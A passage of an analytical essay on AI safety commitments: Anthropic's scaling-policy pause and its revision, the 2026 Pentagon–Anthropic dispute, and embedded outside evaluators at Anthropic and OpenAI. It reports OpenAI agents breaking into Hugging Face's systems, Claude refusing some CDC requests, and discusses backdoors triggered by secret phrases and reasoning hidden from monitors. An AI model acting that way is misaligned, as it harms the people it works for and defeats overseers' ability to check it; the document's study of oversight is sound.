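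Although it had no statutory powers, the British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, examined 16 models in its first year (Hersey, 2024, *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*). OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were among the companies that worked with it (UK AI Safety Institute, *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*). So the loose wording at Bletchley did not prevent cooperation, and it may have helped to start it, since a demand for a binding text in November 2023 could easily have produced no agreement.

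But developers could still choose whether to give access. In September 2025 Hersey said that no rulebook required them to share their models for evaluation, while OpenAI and Anthropic were building closer relationships with the testers. The memoranda with the American institute are voluntary, as is the accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026.

A tester who depends on a company's goodwill may also see less than the public assumes. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*, evaluators complained that current practices suit companies better than regulators or the public. The institute adds that judging whether a model has unforeseen dangerous capabilities is very hard without knowing what data went into it. Clifford's principle of testing the model in the form customers will get would not reveal that data.

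### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic made a more precise promise in September 2023, when it published its Responsible Scaling Policy. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) calls promises of this type *if-then commitments*: if a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place or delay the model. Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023.

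Anthropic's policy ranks models by "AI safety levels", named after the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. The third level covers models that could "substantially increase the risk of deliberately-caused catastrophic harm". Anthropic promised strong measures against misuse of these models, and enough security that criminals and terrorists would be unlikely to steal their weights. It also promised to pause deployment and development as needed to keep to these rules.

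OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks. This is how the three stood in September 2024, as Karnofsky describes them:

| Company | If | Then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | A model reaches a safety level and the safeguards are not ready | Pause deployment and development as needed |
| OpenAI | The risk is still "high" after safeguards | Do not deploy the model |
| OpenAI | The risk is still "critical" after safeguards | Do not develop it further |
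| Google DeepMind | A model reaches a test threshold before safeguards are ready | Put work on hold, or add protocols such as more precise early-warning tests |

The "or" in Google DeepMind's commitment allowed the company to carry on. Anthropic's wording had no such alternative, which is one reason people who wanted regulation took it seriously. Karnofsky hoped that frameworks like these would become prototypes for regulation, and that companies would compete to build the safeguards they needed. Anthropic also relied on the promise when planning its hiring, because it needed enough security staff to have the safeguards ready in time. Legislators who read the policy may have thought a law was less urgent, though this is hard to document.

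The weak part of the companies' if-then commitments was the "if", because it is hard to test whether a model has a dangerous capability. Karnofsky explains that the ideal test for a weapons capability would be to give novices a laboratory and the model, and see whether they could make and release a biological weapon. Nobody can run that experiment. Researchers can have volunteers practise on a harmless substitute, but this is slow and expensive, so most tests are simpler, such as asking the model difficult questions about biology.

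A model that can't answer the questions in a simple test probably can't guide a novice through the whole project. But a model that answers them all may still be no use in a laboratory, or may have memorised the answers. As models improve and pass the easy tests, somebody has to judge whether the threshold has been crossed. Under Anthropic's policy, that was mainly Anthropic, so the company would be deciding whether to stop its own work.

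### The delay of Claude as a signal

Even before it had a written policy, Anthropic gave people reason to believe it would put safety ahead of speed. It had a working version of its chatbot Claude in 2022 but did not release it until March 2023, after OpenAI had launched ChatGPT. In a case study of language model releases as costly signals, CSET interprets this delay as an installment cost that made Anthropic's talk about safety more credible, because the company gave up revenue it could have earned by being first.

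That is a reasonable reading, and the lost opportunity was large, but the public could not see it at the time because hardly anyone knew the model existed. Companies also delay products when they are unreliable or when they lack the computers to serve customers, so an outsider who hears about the delay later needs evidence of the motive. The delay was also evidence about Anthropic as it was in 2022, a small company with no product on sale. Patell and Guest's type shift problem applies to companies as well as states.

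### What changed in version 3.0

Anyone who treated the pause as permanent had overlooked parts of the policy, which had always allowed for revision. Anthropic's board could change it after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, and the company would publish the new version. A version from October 2024 also allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without proper ones, provided that Anthropic openly acknowledged the risk and made the case for regulation to the US government.

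Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force from 24 February 2026, removed the pledge to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic instead promised to publish roadmaps for its safety work and reports on its models' risks.

Anthropic argued mainly that a pause by one company would not make the world safer if the others kept going, because the least careful developers would then set the pace. It had hoped in 2023 that other companies and governments would adopt similar rules, but few had adopted anything as strict. Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic by then, added that the old policy had created pressure to conclude that a model was below the threshold, since the alternative was to stop. On this view, a softer promise could produce more honest assessments.

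Critics replied that the pledge was meant to withstand competitive pressure. A promise to stop that lapses when rivals are close is least likely to apply when a company is most tempted to cut corners. They also argued that if, as Karnofsky said, the company's own staff felt pressure to judge a model safe, outsiders could not know whether earlier judgments had been sound, and the remedy was independent verification rather than a weaker rule.

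Any company would find it hard to justify a pause that only made it fall behind, and Anthropic announced the revision openly. But the objection about incentives seems to be a better argument for outside checks than for dropping the pause. The new condition is also harder to verify than the old one, because an outsider would have to know how good Anthropic's unreleased models and those of its rivals were to tell whether it had a significant lead.

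AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks what companies promise, had suggested a different solution for safety measures that are too burdensome for one company to adopt alone. The company should commit to the measure on condition that it is assured all the others will do the same, and explain how it could get that assurance. This would have preserved a definite promise and let governments know what they needed to arrange. AI Lab Watch also advised companies to distinguish their plans from binding commitments. Anthropic did not clearly break its word, because it used a procedure that it had published. But many readers had treated as binding something that the company was free to turn back into a plan.

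### One promise rewritten

Sunak's sentence at Bletchley, that "we will work together on testing" new models before their release, could have read as follows:

> From 1 January 2024, the company will give the UK AI Safety Institute access to every new model that the company's launch materials describe as more capable than its previous best. Access will begin at least 30 days before members of the public or paying customers can use the model, including as a preview or an experiment. The institute will get the model in every form that customers will. On launch day, the institute will publish the date its access began, or state that it had none. The company has broken this promise if the institute had no access, or had it for fewer than 30 days.

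| Element | Sunak's sentence | The rewritten promise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actor | "We" | One named company |
| Act | "Work together on testing" | Give the institute access in every form that customers will get |
| Date | Before release | 30 days before the first use by the public or customers |
| Threshold | "New AI models" | Any model that the company advertises as better than its previous best |
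| Evidence of failure | None | The institute's published date, or its statement that it had no access |

The threshold relies on advertising because Wang and colleagues found that every company published its models' capabilities. To avoid the test, a company would have to tell its customers that the new model was no improvement. Usually only the company knows how much computing power it used, so outsiders would struggle to check a threshold based on that, even though it would look more scientific.

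Under this wording, Google would have had to give the institute Gemini 2.5 Pro in February 2025, whether or not it called the model "experimental". The government would also have to give up some secrecy. Donelan declined to name the models the institute was testing, but the new promise works only if the institute publishes a date for each one.

The rewritten promise still doesn't commit the company to act on a dangerous result. That would require a second promise, like Karnofsky's if-then commitments, and the companies' questions in February 2024 suggest that they would have resisted it. Even a refusal to make the rewritten promise would have been useful in November 2023, because the government would have learned before the summit ended that it had no agreement on access.

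## The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over lawful uses, 2026

Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the US military on terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. It could not see whether the military kept to those terms, so it had to trust the Pentagon, just as governments had to trust AI companies that made safety promises in 2023. The Pentagon then demanded the right to "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused, and on 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products.

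Much of the negotiation is now public because Anthropic sued. The fullest account is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out the facts neither side disputed. Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic, but an appeals court in Washington later ruled against the company in a parallel case, so her chronology is safer to rely on than her conclusions.

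### The terms of the partnership

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Those partners accepted a usage policy looser than the one for ordinary customers. By January 2026 the policy allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare".

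For a long time the Pentagon did not treat these limits as a danger. After 18 months of vetting, its counterintelligence agency cleared Anthropic to support top secret work, and in July 2025 the department signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let it and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic later dated this demand to September 2025, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two exclusions. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every departmental contract for AI services, so accepting Anthropic's exclusions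 would now have meant making an exception to a general rule.

### What "lawful" left open

The government already had to obey the law, so a contract for all lawful uses would have removed Anthropic's limits without adding any. A supplier that signed in 2026 would also have been agreeing to whatever was lawful in 2028, because Congress can amend statutes and the executive can rewrite or reinterpret its own regulations.

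Surveillance shows the difficulty best because some of it is lawful but still contested. Anthropic argued that AI would let a government watch Americans in ways that legislators had not foreseen when they wrote the law. Suppose an agency lawfully buys the location records of a million phones. Its analysts might have time to study a few hundred of them, while a model could profile every owner. The purchase would still be lawful, but many people would call the result mass surveillance.

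Anthropic's own terms were ambiguous too. "Mass" needs a number or some other test, and it is unclear whether a weapon counts as autonomous if an officer approves a list of targets but not each shot. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, exchanged draft contract language from December to March, so they could have dealt with these questions.

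The Pentagon and Anthropic could not find wording that avoided the question of who decides which uses are allowed. Under the Pentagon's wording, its lawyers would normally judge whether a use was lawful, often in secret. Anthropic's wording would give a private company grounds to object to uses those lawyers had approved. The Pentagon has said that it does not intend to use Claude for either excluded purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the dispute was mainly over who had the power to rule those uses out.

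### The government's case and the supplier's

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that the Pentagon's other vendors had never raised them and "would never hold any veto power" over the department. A serious argument for his position is that voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company, and that a commander can't plan an operation around a supplier's opinion of what "mass" means. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the government's position, objects to the operational uncertainty created when the vendor of a mission-critical system reserves control over lawful military uses.

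The limits might also grow. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer told the appeals court in May that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines". Anthropic had shown that it could revise its commitments when its rewritten safety policy took effect on the day Amodei met Hegseth, although that revision loosened a promise.

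Amodei conceded in a public statement on 26 February that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and said that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. Anthropic claimed only that it knew how its models failed and did not think Claude reliable enough to fight without human control. A manufacturer can set that kind of limit on its product without making military decisions.

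The comparison works less well for surveillance. Anthropic had a technical worry, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But its main objection was political, and a more reliable model would not remove it. A company may still decline business on political grounds, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Up to this point the two claims were compatible, because the Pentagon could refuse to buy a product with conditions attached and Anthropic could refuse to sell it without them. Hegseth then threatened to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label the government normally keeps for firms tied to foreign adversaries, unless it accepted "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. on 27 February. Alternatively, he said, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. He was thus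 threatening to label Anthropic a danger to national security while also treating it as essential.

### From the deadline to the designation

Amodei ended his statement of 26 February by saying that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" provide the access that the Pentagon wanted. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, Trump posted his order to all federal agencies. It gave those that already used Claude, including the Pentagon, six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", and barred every military contractor from any commercial activity with it.

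The paperwork came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page justification dated 2 March, Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received the letter on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### What the Pentagon misread

Some of the Pentagon's reasons rested on plain mistakes. In his memorandum, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Anthropic cannot do this, because it hands over a finished model that does not change in service and that the company cannot reach. To alter the model's behaviour, Anthropic would have to train a replacement, which the Pentagon would test before installing. Lin wrote that the company could have "readily dispelled" this misunderstanding if anyone had asked.

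Michael also wrote that Anthropic wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that this referred to a meeting on 4 December 2025, at which Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its red lines. Anthropic was apparently offering flexibility, but Michael understandably took the offer as a demand for an approval role. An absolute ban would have given Anthropic no part in any operation, whereas an exception by telephone meant that an officer might have to ask the company for permission during a battle.

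Another grievance was that an unnamed Anthropic executive had asked a military software vendor about Claude's use in an operation. Michael took this as a challenge to the use. The record doesn't show whether the executive was worried about ethics, the law or Claude's ability to do the job. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection.

After months of litigation, the two sides still described the terms differently. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic's terms prohibited "battlefield management applications" and "weapons development", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). By Lin's account, Anthropic had offered to drop everything except the two exclusions. Michael may have been referring to earlier terms, or reading the exclusion for autonomous weapons broadly.

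### What either side could check

| Question | What the evidence could show | What remained a matter of trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the Pentagon use Claude for an excluded purpose? | Almost nothing to Anthropic, which cannot see the Pentagon's prompts | Nearly everything |
| Can Anthropic interfere with a model in service? | The company has no access to it | Very little |
| Does a new model contain hidden behaviour? | The Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each model before approving it | Rare or deliberately concealed behaviour |
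| Will Anthropic add restrictions later? | The current contract and past changes | Its future intentions |

Anthropic had little power to enforce its exclusions, though it was accused of seizing a veto. The exclusions were purely contractual. Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the monitor can't block anything. The Pentagon's secret and top secret networks are also cut off from outside networks, as IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* notes, so Anthropic could not have monitored use remotely.

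An audit would still have been possible in principle. Anthropic had clearance for top secret work, so its cleared staff could have examined a sample of logs inside the Pentagon. An inspector from another part of government could have done the same and told the company only whether there had been a breach. Either would have needed the Pentagon's consent, and Hegseth would have seen the first as more interference.

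The wording would have affected what an auditor could do. An auditor with good logs might be able to determine whether a person approved each strike, which is a question of fact. But the lawfulness of a use is a matter of legal opinion, so an auditor's disagreement with the Pentagon's lawyers would not have established a breach.

The Pentagon could check more, though not everything. Suppose a new model misbehaves on one request in 10,000. Testers who try 1,000 random prompts have a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and with 30,000 prompts the chance falls to 5%. But if someone trained the model to misbehave only when a prompt contained a secret phrase, testers would probably miss it even after a million ordinary prompts. Government lawyers made a version of this argument in July, when they called AI models "staggeringly enormous and opaque", according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's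 measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

But this applies to every supplier. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model, which left it arguing that it could not trust Anthropic in particular. The government's conduct did not fit that argument well. In April, according to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

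On 27 February, as the Pentagon cut its ties with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own deal to supply the department. In a memorandum to employees, later published by The Information, Amodei called the deal's "safety layer" "safety theater" and said that much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon were saying about the deal was "just straight up lies". The memorandum is poor evidence of what the deal contained, because he was writing about a rival within hours of losing the government's business. A technical layer that blocks requests could restrain a customer in a way that Anthropic's contract could not, but only if the customer can't switch it off and somebody independent learns what it has blocked. Some OpenAI and Google employees supported Anthropic in court in a personal capacity, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department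 of War*.

### Misunderstanding or real disagreement

The dispute grew as the two sides explained themselves, whereas a mere misunderstanding should have shrunk. Amodei set out the reasons for his exclusions in a detailed email on 15 January, and by the meeting of 24 February each side could describe the other's position fairly well. When the government later gave up its claim that Anthropic could tamper with a deployed model, it kept the designation and defended it with a different argument.

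The two courts in effect disagreed about whether a chance to respond would have mattered. Lin thought it would have corrected the Pentagon's central error before the Pentagon acted. The appeals court excused the lack of notice because, in words quoted in Anthropic's petition, an earlier hearing "would not have affected" the secretary's decision. The appeals court was probably right about the outcome, since the correction eventually came and changed nothing. That also fits Lin's own finding that the government wanted to punish Anthropic for criticising it in public, because better information about software would not have changed that motive.

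Michael's "very close here" is the best evidence on the other side, since he evidently thought on 4 March that a text was within reach. Lin found it plausible that the government would have made a quiet deal once it had punished the company publicly. But the two sides might well have had to make the text vaguer before both could sign it. For example, the Pentagon could have stated in the contract that it had no intention of using Claude for the two purposes. That would have given Anthropic a sentence to cite while leaving the Pentagon free to decide. Britain and France accepted this kind of constructive ambiguity in 1912. Because Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude, it would have given up less than it might seem.

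The misunderstandings were real and probably made the break more bitter, but the underlying conflict was about authority. Similarly, Warnke learned in 1968, by asking Rabin precisely what "introduce" meant, that their governments wanted different things. The two governments later stopped asking, whereas Hegseth set a deadline.

### The courts and the contracts by December 2026

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in two courts.

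| | California | Washington, D.C. |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| First ruling | 26 March: order blocked for the time being | 8 April: order left in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation upheld, 2–1 |
| Effect | A permanent injunction against the broader measures | The Pentagon may exclude Anthropic from its contracts |

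The rulings conflict less than the headlines suggested. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the second law defines risk more broadly and does not require a hostile supplier. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the Washington judges accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but held that the law turned "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They disagreed with Lin about the cause of the designation, which in their view followed from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and had nothing to do with its public advocacy.

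The majority's reasoning about the technology is partly persuasive. Anthropic can't enforce its contract from a distance, but it decides how to train its models, and training can make a model refuse a task. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic then worked to fix the problem. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority cited such refusals and also relied on the possibility that Anthropic could push updates. The argument about updates is weaker, because the Pentagon tests every replacement model before it goes into service.

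The military took months to stop using Claude. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* reported that the military was still using the model in its bombing campaign in Iran in late March. On 11 September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described a fast-tracked migration due to move all classified work off Anthropic's models by October. On 20 November, Michael said that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities" or for anything that Anthropic refused to do, which does not rule out other uses. The Washington ruling does not bar the company from the rest of the federal government.

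On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the request was still pending. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

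## The promise of employee-like access for outside evaluators, 2026

Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, and outsiders have usually known just as little about what happens inside Anthropic and its rivals. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work in their companies with much the same access as staff. By the end of November Anthropic had given one team close to that level of access, while OpenAI had signed four narrower agreements.

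The promises followed an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents, AI models that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, and one from another nonprofit investigated. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they began with two days on site and ended up with six. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated well below that of human researchers.

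### What Amodei and Altman promised

On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to improve its models more slowly. Embedded evaluators were the first step of his plan, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, and he promised them permanent, employee-level access. He also said they should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". The same day Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote of "employee-like access" for evaluators and pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

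Neither phrase specifies which employee. A new engineer, a risk researcher and a chief scientist have access to very different information, and large companies keep some secrets from most of their staff. A company could therefore withhold a lot from an evaluator with "employee-like" access without breaking its promise. But almost any employee can talk to a colleague without asking permission and read at least some of the company's internal messages, so readers were entitled to expect that much.

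A Reuters story in The Indian Express, *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, reports that OpenAI "agreed days later" with Amodei on publication, saying that assessors should have "editorial independence". OpenAI's phrase overlaps with Amodei's, but an evaluator can be free to choose its own words while the company decides what the evaluator investigates and which facts it may use. OpenAI's other statements that month suggested this narrower reading, saying that companies and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing, and that companies could protect sensitive information. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them. These conditions are reasonable for a contractor, but an employee doesn't negotiate the scope of a job before opening a document.

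On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes it as a pledge to partner with "independent external auditors or evaluators". OpenAI says it committed under the accord to independent assessments of its safety controls. Neither description mentions employee-like access or a right to publish, so a yearly visit from an auditor would probably satisfy both. This made the accord much easier for OpenAI to keep than its other public promise on the subject.

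### The agreement between Anthropic and METR

The companies' negotiating positions were tougher than their public statements. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. Both companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Ideas under discussion included having company staff watch the embedded teams at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. By 8 October its position had apparently softened.

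On 14 October METR published its own proposals, which included private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about redactions and limits on access. That month it also proposed which kind of employee to compare evaluators with, saying that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have".

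Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day and made a very similar comparison. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment, the problem of making models do what their developers intend. Customer data, legally privileged material and the models' architecture remain off limits.

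METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed.

METR is the only evaluator in the scheme's third and highest tier. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may dispute. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.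 Anthropic has said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards.

### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. California sued the company that week, and the state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 showing a "loss of control", as ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

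Apollo has the largest known team, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. Apollo divides this into four testable claims: that training did not reward such behaviour, that strong tests do not bring it out, that it has not happened during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. It plans two reports.

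Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to review some of the tests OpenAI runs to detect deception and similar behaviour. It can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read their raw *chains of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out these terms in unusual detail.

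METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. It can sample saved versions of the model and monitoring records, and will set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this arrangement was "less expansive" than what METR had proposed. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring systems.

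Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down.

The comparison below covers the three agreements with the clearest terms. The entries on Slack, OpenAI's staff messaging tool, are based on a statement by Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale.

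| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | The company's risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models could covertly subvert their developers' aims | OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Duration | No fixed term reported | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access to staff | Staff may share information as with a colleague | Approved contacts; OpenAI must be told of others | Not mentioned in the published terms |
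| Internal messages | Tools roughly on a par with the risk teams' | No Slack | No Slack |
| Redactions | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Right to publish | No veto by Anthropic | Two reports; a special rule for what staff say | Editorial control, but no results on internal-only models |
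| Funding | METR takes no payment | Unclear | No payment; OpenAI covers computing costs |

As a general policy, METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to models and tokens for running them, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

The most unusual term governs what OpenAI's staff tell Apollo. If an engineer says that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo can't publish this on the engineer's word. It must either establish the fact independently or get OpenAI to confirm it in a formal statement, which the agreement calls an *attestation*. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

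The rule is defensible because an engineer can be mistaken and a company should have a chance to correct an error before it is published. But the rule also gives OpenAI advance notice of what its staff have been saying, and with only a few approved contacts, OpenAI might easily guess who said it. An employee with bad news who isn't on the approved list can't start a substantive conversation with Apollo until Apollo has brought in OpenAI. METR's proposal of private interviews was meant for such employees.

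### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise

Von Arx told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. She said, "Imagine being an 'employee'" who could discuss company information only with approved coworkers and had no Slack. Her objection holds without a generous reading of Altman's words, because nearly every employee has the things she described as missing.

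Transluce, one of OpenAI's assessors, agrees on the main point, writing that its access was "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, is harsher and argues that a truly independent investigation would not leave OpenAI with the final say over so much. Mowshowitz is pleased that the pilots exist, since nobody forced OpenAI to run them, and thinks it chose good partners. But he concludes that the pilots do not meet Altman's commitment.

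OpenAI replied that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, according to the NPR story carried by Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said OpenAI was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

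The lack of an agreed industry standard might explain why OpenAI wanted to begin with a pilot, but it doesn't explain why the pilot leaves out things that Altman's phrase had seemed to include. METR had published a proposal a month earlier, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its terms fell short of it. Anthropic's agreement was also public.

The point about deepening access is stronger, because a company that has never had outsiders working in its offices may sensibly start with a few of them and a short list of documents. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader access, but they have not settled the details, so "deepen" is for now another ambiguous commitment. If the next agreement allowed unsupervised interviews and access to internal messages, OpenAI could fairly say that the pilots were a first step towards what Altman had promised.

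Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI's announcement cited the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. The pilots appear to meet the terms of the accord, and perhaps exceed them. Altman made his pledge in September in response to a rival's essay, on the day it appeared and before anyone had worked out what evaluators would see. He may have meant it and then learned from his lawyers and security staff how much it would involve. If so, OpenAI could say which part of the pledge it no longer intends to keep, but it has not.

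### The October dismissals

In October OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. The three later said they were worried that OpenAI was retreating from its promise on embedded evaluators. When the terms came out in November, Korbak called Altman's words "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

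OpenAI says publicly that it is not walking anything back and that the pilots are a first phase. NPR's story gives no company explanation for the dismissals, and the three employees' worry about evaluators is not evidence that OpenAI dismissed them for it. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, treats the firings as a warning about self-policing in general. That worry is reasonable whatever the reason for the firings, since employees who have just seen three colleagues fired may be less frank with an evaluator, particularly if OpenAI knows who is talking to whom.

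Korbak is well placed to comment because he had managed this kind of access from the inside. But he had also recently been dismissed, and he was interpreting Altman's intentions rather than reporting a conversation with him. His view of the terms is easier to rely on because anyone can compare the terms with the pledge.

### Anthropic by the same standard

Anthropic's agreement with METR would pass the test that Von Arx applied to OpenAI, at least on talking to colleagues, but it doesn't give METR full employee access. A member of Anthropic's risk team could presumably learn something about the architecture of the model under review, which METR normally can't.

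Anthropic's reason for limiting access is that evaluators may also work for other companies. This is a real concern, since METR now also has an agreement with OpenAI. METR's embedded team already works separately from colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects, but Anthropic evidently thinks that isn't enough. It says it generally tries to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

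The exclusion could matter for safety. If a new design allowed a model to do more of its reasoning without writing it down, a monitor that reads the written reasoning would catch less, and an evaluator who didn't know about the design might not think to ask. One of Reuters' sources said that information companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to judging a model's risk. The exclusion of customer data is easier to defend on privacy grounds, though it probably hides some evidence of how people misuse Claude. Legal privilege is hard to assess from outside because a company can involve lawyers in almost any incident investigation.

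Anthropic's arrangements with its other evaluators are further from what Amodei promised. He wanted evaluators to publish key findings "without editorial control", but SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right of approval with new firms while they learn how its models work and establish a working relationship. This resembles OpenAI's argument that access will deepen, and it deserves as much patience and suspicion.

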